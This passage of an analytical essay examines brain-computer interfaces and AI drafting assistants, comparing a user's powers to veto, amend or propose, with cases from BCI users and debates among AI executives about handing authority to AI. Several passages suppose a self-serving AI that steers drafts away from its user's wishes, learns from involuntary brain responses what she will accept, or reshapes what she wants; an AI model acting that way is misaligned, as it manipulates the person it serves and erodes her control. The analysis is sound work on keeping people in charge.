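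The experiment is less informative about how people refuse on their own initiative, since participants were responding to a signal on a screen. The researchers also did not decode refusals from brain activity, but knew that someone had cancelled a movement because the person hadn't moved. People using their own hands can refuse by doing nothing, and a BCI has to act slowly enough to preserve that option.

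### Steering a cursor without knowing it

In an experiment by Thorsten Zander, Laurens Krol and colleagues, people controlled a computer without intending to. *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (2016) describes a cursor that jumped around a small grid, at first in random directions. Participants watched the cursor and knew which corner was the target, but did not know they could affect its movement. After each jump, a program estimated from their EEG how well the move had matched what they expected. The program then made the cursor more likely to move in directions that had drawn a favorable response.

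The cursor reached the target in roughly half as many moves as when it moved at random. If the participants had been thinking of a different corner, their responses would presumably have led the cursor there. They therefore had considerable influence over the cursor, as measured by how the outcome changes with a person's wishes.

Zander's participants reacted to the moves they saw, and the program used their reactions, but they never refused a move. To refuse something, a person has to know that there is a proposal and that their response will count against it. They also need to be able to hold the response back, as Harrell does when he lets an error pass, and Zander's participants had no reason to try. Their brain activity worked more like information for the proposer than like a veto, and such information would greatly help the treasurer of the tennis club.

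People who use these devices every day have asked for ways to keep some of their brain activity from being used. Harrell can switch off speech detection, and a "privacy mode" stops the system from saving his data. His computer cursor pauses whenever he looks at the BCI's own screen, so stray signals don't cause clicks. Smith worked with Neuralink's engineers on a "parking spot" for his cursor. When the cursor is there, he says, he can watch a show or take a nap without worrying about it.

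## Which role a person would keep when the AI proposes

Smith and Harrell use their implants because ALS took away their speech. Several companies also want healthy people to connect their brains to computers, partly to keep up with AI. Promoters of the idea disagree about what such a person would still contribute if an AI drafted most of what the person said or did.

### What advocates of merging expect from people

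Musk thinks the main problem is speed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he says Neuralink's long-term aim is to improve the "symbiosis" between humans and AI by raising bandwidth, the rate at which they exchange information. He estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He says an AI that exchanges trillions of bits per second would wait so long for a human's words that the conversation would be "like talking to a tree".

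The estimate is rough because a token, or piece of text, usually carries several bits, and Musk reasons only that nobody produces 86,400 tokens in the 86,400 seconds of a day. The gap is so large that this imprecision hardly matters. In September 2026 he put the human peak at about 100 bits per second, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). He added that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines.

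When Fridman asks what use humans would be to a superintelligence, Musk suggests that they could be a "source of will". In his simplified picture of the brain, the cortex does the thinking, mostly to satisfy the basic drives of the much less intelligent limbic system. A benign AI might do the same for people.

The person would then supply the wants, and the AI would work out how to satisfy them. But the cortex and the limbic system share a body, so neither can do well if the other is failing, whereas an AI could do well even if its user did not. An AI could also make people happy by changing what they want, which is the kind of power Lukes described.

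Musk doubts that people will have the final say. In 2020 he forecast a future controlled by the "combined will of the people of Earth" (CleanTechnica, *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People”*, 2020). But in an October 2026 interview, published in an edited translation, he called it unworkable for humans to control everything once machines are far more intelligent than they are (虎嗅网, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能*, 2026). He expects a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. A faster channel would let people tell such an AI more, but it would not oblige the AI to act on what they told it.

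In *The Merge* (2017), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a merger between humans and AI "probably our best-case scenario". He feared that humans and superhuman AI would fight if both wanted to be the dominant species, and hoped they would form one team whose members care about each other. The merger might take the form of electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that people who befriend chatbots have not merged with them.

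Altman doesn't explain in his essay who would make the team's decisions. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. If so, the machines were already setting the agenda, and people could do little more than put the phone down, which Altman found very hard.

In January 2026, Altman and five co-founders announced Merge Labs, which hopes to use ultrasound to read the activity of many more neurons than present implants do. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain-computer interfaces as a more direct way to express intent, and predicts that they will depend on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The AI has to supply more of the message when the signals are weaker.

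Alex Blania, another co-founder, instead tells Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that people need to use AI to become more imaginative and to "understand things better". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise presents the fusion of people and machines as a way to keep a collective grasp on the world. If AI did improve people's understanding, that would help approvers more than another right would, since Aghion and Tirole's boss gains little from her authority when she can't judge the projects. But Mikhail Shapiro, also a co-founder, notes that ultrasound might be able to change brain activity as well as record it. A device that did both could change the wishes it was supposed to convey.

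### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies were arguing about how much people should decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over other decisions that AI makes better would be as irrational as insisting on driving.

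Mills also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussing decisions where lives are at stake, said "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

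Amodei answered that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about "human control and agency" without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

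The report on Anthropic's employees relies on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how common the view is. Amodei's distinction is useful but incomplete, because a self-driving car differs from an AI that governs more in what people can still do than in whether the AI's job counts as a task. The passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, can ask it to stop, and can go back to driving as long as she remembers how. An AI that governed would also choose which questions came up, and citizens might have no way to leave.

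Some people think there is nothing left to decide. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over the running of society. He said people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an AI developer who expected a benevolent AI to rule and could see no alternative, though the developer would not have preferred it. Springdale's school administrators kept quiet for a similar reason, since people who are sure of losing rarely make a proposal.

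### Six powers and three designs

"Human control" could describe someone who writes every instruction or someone who can only press a stop button. It is clearer to ask separately whether a person can raise a matter, amend a draft, choose from a menu, refuse, set the default, or withdraw from the arrangement. These distinctions come from the study of legislatures and firms, and applying them to BCIs is an inference.

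An AI that handles a BCI user's messages could be designed in several ways. In one design, the AI writes a reply and sends it after five seconds unless the user stops it. In another, it sends nothing until she approves. In a third, she decides to write to someone, tells the AI what to say and edits the draft.

| Power | AI acts unless stopped | AI acts only if approved | Person asks and edits |
|---|---|---|---|
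| Raise a matter | No | No | Yes |
| Amend | No | No | Yes |
| Choose from a menu | No | If the AI offers one | Yes, by asking for more drafts |
| Refuse | Yes, if she is quick enough | Yes | Yes |
| Fix the default | No | No | Partly, by writing her own text |
| Withdraw | With an off switch | With an off switch | With an off switch |

Real devices mix these designs. Smith's chat application gives him a menu of replies and also lets him type his own. Harrell composes his sentences but often settles for one that is mostly right.

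The user can refuse in all three designs, but her silence has different effects in the first two. If she falls asleep, the first AI goes on sending messages and the second stops. A missed signal has the same effect as silence. Chavarriaga and Millán's program, which used people's brain responses to detect wrong moves, missed about a quarter of them. An AI that relied on such a program for its stop signals would carry out about one in four of the actions its user objected to.

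An off switch is separate from the other five powers. Someone who can switch the AI off only by asking it to has a weaker right to withdraw than Harrell, who can turn off speech detection himself.

### What a right to refuse guarantees

The strength of the veto test is that an informed person who can refuse without penalty can't end up worse off than the default. This holds however clever the AI is, whatever its goals and however many drafts it writes. The person doesn't have to trust the AI or understand how it works, as long as she can compare its proposal with the default. A veto may be enough for someone who, like Montesquieu's king, mainly wants to protect what they already have.

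A veto protects a person less when using it takes effort. Suppose a BCI user's ideal is 50 on the club's line, the AI's drafts lean toward 80, and the default is 40. If refusing takes no effort, the outcome is 60, as in the club. Now suppose that the effort of making any signal is as bad for her as being 5 points further from her ideal. If the AI acts unless she stops it, stopping it leaves her 10 points from her ideal and adds effort equivalent to another 5, so she lets through anything up to 65. She can then end up 15 points from her ideal, when she would have been only 10 points away if the AI had done nothing.

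If the AI has to wait for approval, the same effort protects her. The effort of approving is equivalent to losing 5 points, and doing nothing takes no effort, so the AI has to come within 5 points of her ideal before she will approve. The outcome is 55. These figures are illustrative, but they give a reason to prefer designs in which the AI does not act if a tired person fails to respond. The disadvantage is that she will also miss some proposals she would have liked, because they were not worth the effort of approving.

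The other condition, that the person can tell whether refusing is better for her, is harder to meet. In September 2026 Altman told the UN Security Council that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A person who doesn't understand a decision can still refuse, but the guarantee no longer applies.

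### What the choice of proposal decides

The guarantee is also weak. When the user can refuse freely and the default is 40, the AI gives her 60, which is no better for her than the default. Her veto rules out outcomes below 40 and above 60, and the AI chooses among the rest.

The range of acceptable written messages is usually very wide. If a friend asks a question and the only alternative to the AI's draft is a late reply or none, hundreds of drafts may be acceptable. The AI decides which of them the friend reads, and the user may never think of the others. In the experiments on co-writing, people could edit everything and still took up topics that the assistant had suggested. The proposal test also covers messages that nobody drafts, because a user who can only answer drafts can't send an apology if the AI never drafts one.

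The proposer's advantage shrinks when the vetoer has a good default and knows it. At a default of 50, the AI can't move the outcome at all. A fast typist who uses an AI to save a few seconds is close to that position, and it would be misleading to say that the AI controls her letters just because it writes the first draft.

### When refusing gets harder

Suppose that after a year of accepting the AI's drafts, the user writes more slowly on her own and her friends have come to expect quick replies. Refusing a draft now leaves her at 20 instead of 40. Her ideal, the AI's aims and her right to refuse have not changed, but the outcome moves from 60 to 80. Neither test detects this change, because the AI is in control under the proposal test both before and after it, and the user is in control under the veto test both times.

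At each step, accepting left her at least as well off as refusing. Yet she began 10 points from her ideal and is now 30 points away, so she would have been better off never starting. Her veto protected her from any draft worse than the default at the time, but not from a gradual fall in the default. If she had foreseen the fall, she could have demanded more for her early approvals, as the patient captains did when each budget set the next year's default. A gradual change is hard to foresee, and TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports that Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly".

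Some designs are more robust than others. In the table, each signal again takes effort worth 5 points, and editing a draft takes 5 points more than approving it.

| Design | Outcome at a default of 40 | Outcome at a default of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts unless stopped | 65 | 80 |
| AI acts only if approved | 55 | 75 |
| Person asks and edits | 55 | 55 |

The right to amend protects the user from the falling default because she can correct a bad draft instead of rejecting it and getting the default. But this protection depends on how easy editing is. If avoiding the extra effort of editing were worth 20 points to her, the AI could draft 70 at a default of 20, and she would let it stand. Harrell's minute-long corrections suggest that editing can take a lot of effort, even for someone correcting words he chose himself.

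A right to withdraw loses value as the default gets worse. In the first month, switching the AI off would take her back to 40. After a year it would take her back to only 20, and she would need time to regain her old speed. She could keep the default from falling by writing some messages herself, much as Oregon did when it guaranteed school districts last year's budget. A manufacturer could help by keeping the unassisted keyboard as good as the assisted one.

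The default can also get worse for people who never use the AI. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) says entrepreneurs and investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. If most colleagues answered at machine speed, someone with no implant would fall behind without having accepted anything.

All this is inference about BCIs, and it does not fit Smith well. ALS lowered his default before he had an implant, and the AI gave him a new option. Dependence would hurt him most if he stopped practicing with the on-screen keyboard, because typing is his only way to say something Grok has not suggested.

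### When the interface reveals what she would accept

The AI could also learn from a BCI what its user will accept. In the earlier example, a chair whose ideal was 50 gained 40 points because the treasurer thought her ideal might be 30 and offered only 60. If her brain responses revealed her ideal, he would offer 100 and her gain would disappear, though her veto would be as strong as before.

Musk's claim that faster communication improves alignment holds for an AI that wants only what its user wants. If such an AI couldn't tell whether the user's ideal was 30 or 50, it might aim for 40. Once it knew her ideal was 50, it would give her 50, which is 10 points closer to her ideal. With the grasping AI, the same knowledge would put her 40 points farther away.

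Before either AI learns her ideal, the outcome is 10 points away from it, at 40 with one AI and 60 with the other. She is equally satisfied with both, so her satisfaction does not tell her which kind she has. By the time she finds out, the AI may already know her ideal. This is a reason to be careful about what an interface reveals, even when the early results are good. Musk mentions the need for better communication with an AI that is friendly and willing to serve people. The formal result supports him in that case, but it does not support the idea that more bandwidth would make an unfriendly AI safer.

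The AI learns what a person wants to say from the words she decides to send. From her involuntary responses to drafts, like those that steered Zander's cursor, it might also learn how bad a draft can get before she refuses it. A device could prevent this by giving the drafting program only the words and choices she has deliberately sent. This restriction would make a program that shared her aims draft less well for her, but it would preserve some of the benefit of secrecy if the program did not share them.

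A user might welcome the first signs of the loss, because she would have less to read. As the AI learned which draft she would accept, it could offer three drafts instead of five, and then only one. In Kartik and colleagues' model, a proposer who no longer needs to guess what the other party will accept also offers a shorter menu.

### How much one answer can carry

A person who approves a message may contribute very little of the information in it. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and less when the answer is predictable. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of proposed commands, so each answer conveys about 0.2 bits on average. A choice among five equally likely drafts conveys about 2.3 bits. A 100-word message has about 500 letters and, on a common estimate of one bit per letter for English, carries several hundred bits. If the user picks it from five drafts, nearly all of that information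 comes from elsewhere.

This is a problem for speed as a measure of symbiosis. In the earlier illustration, Smith took two minutes to type a 20-word reply and ten seconds to choose one from the drafts. The reply has about 100 bits, so he sends text at 10 bits per second when he chooses a draft, but his choice supplies only about 0.2 bits per second. He contributes about 0.8 bits per second when he types. The drafts therefore speed up the conversation but reduce how much he expresses per second. Anyone who wants higher bandwidth to keep people involved should measure the information the person contributes, not the length of the message.

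The count somewhat understates the approver's contribution, since a draft may contain information that she supplied earlier. If the AI has read years of her letters, its drafts will reflect her views and phrasing. But that information shows what she used to want, and choosing among drafts may be her only chance to tell the AI that she has changed her mind.

A few bits can also matter a great deal. A patient's yes or no to an operation is one bit. Short answers also add up when each new set of drafts takes account of the last choice, and ten choices among five drafts can distinguish nearly ten million possibilities. Musk says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a word or an image can convey a great deal to someone who already has the idea in mind, and that having to compress a thought may help people find what is essential in it. He expects faster communication to be more verbose.

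How much a 2.3-bit choice among five drafts matters to the user depends on how the drafts differ. If a friend invites her to dinner and the drafts range from a warm yes to a firm no, her choice may settle everything she cares about. If all five accept, she can choose how cheerful to sound, but the AI has already decided that she is going.
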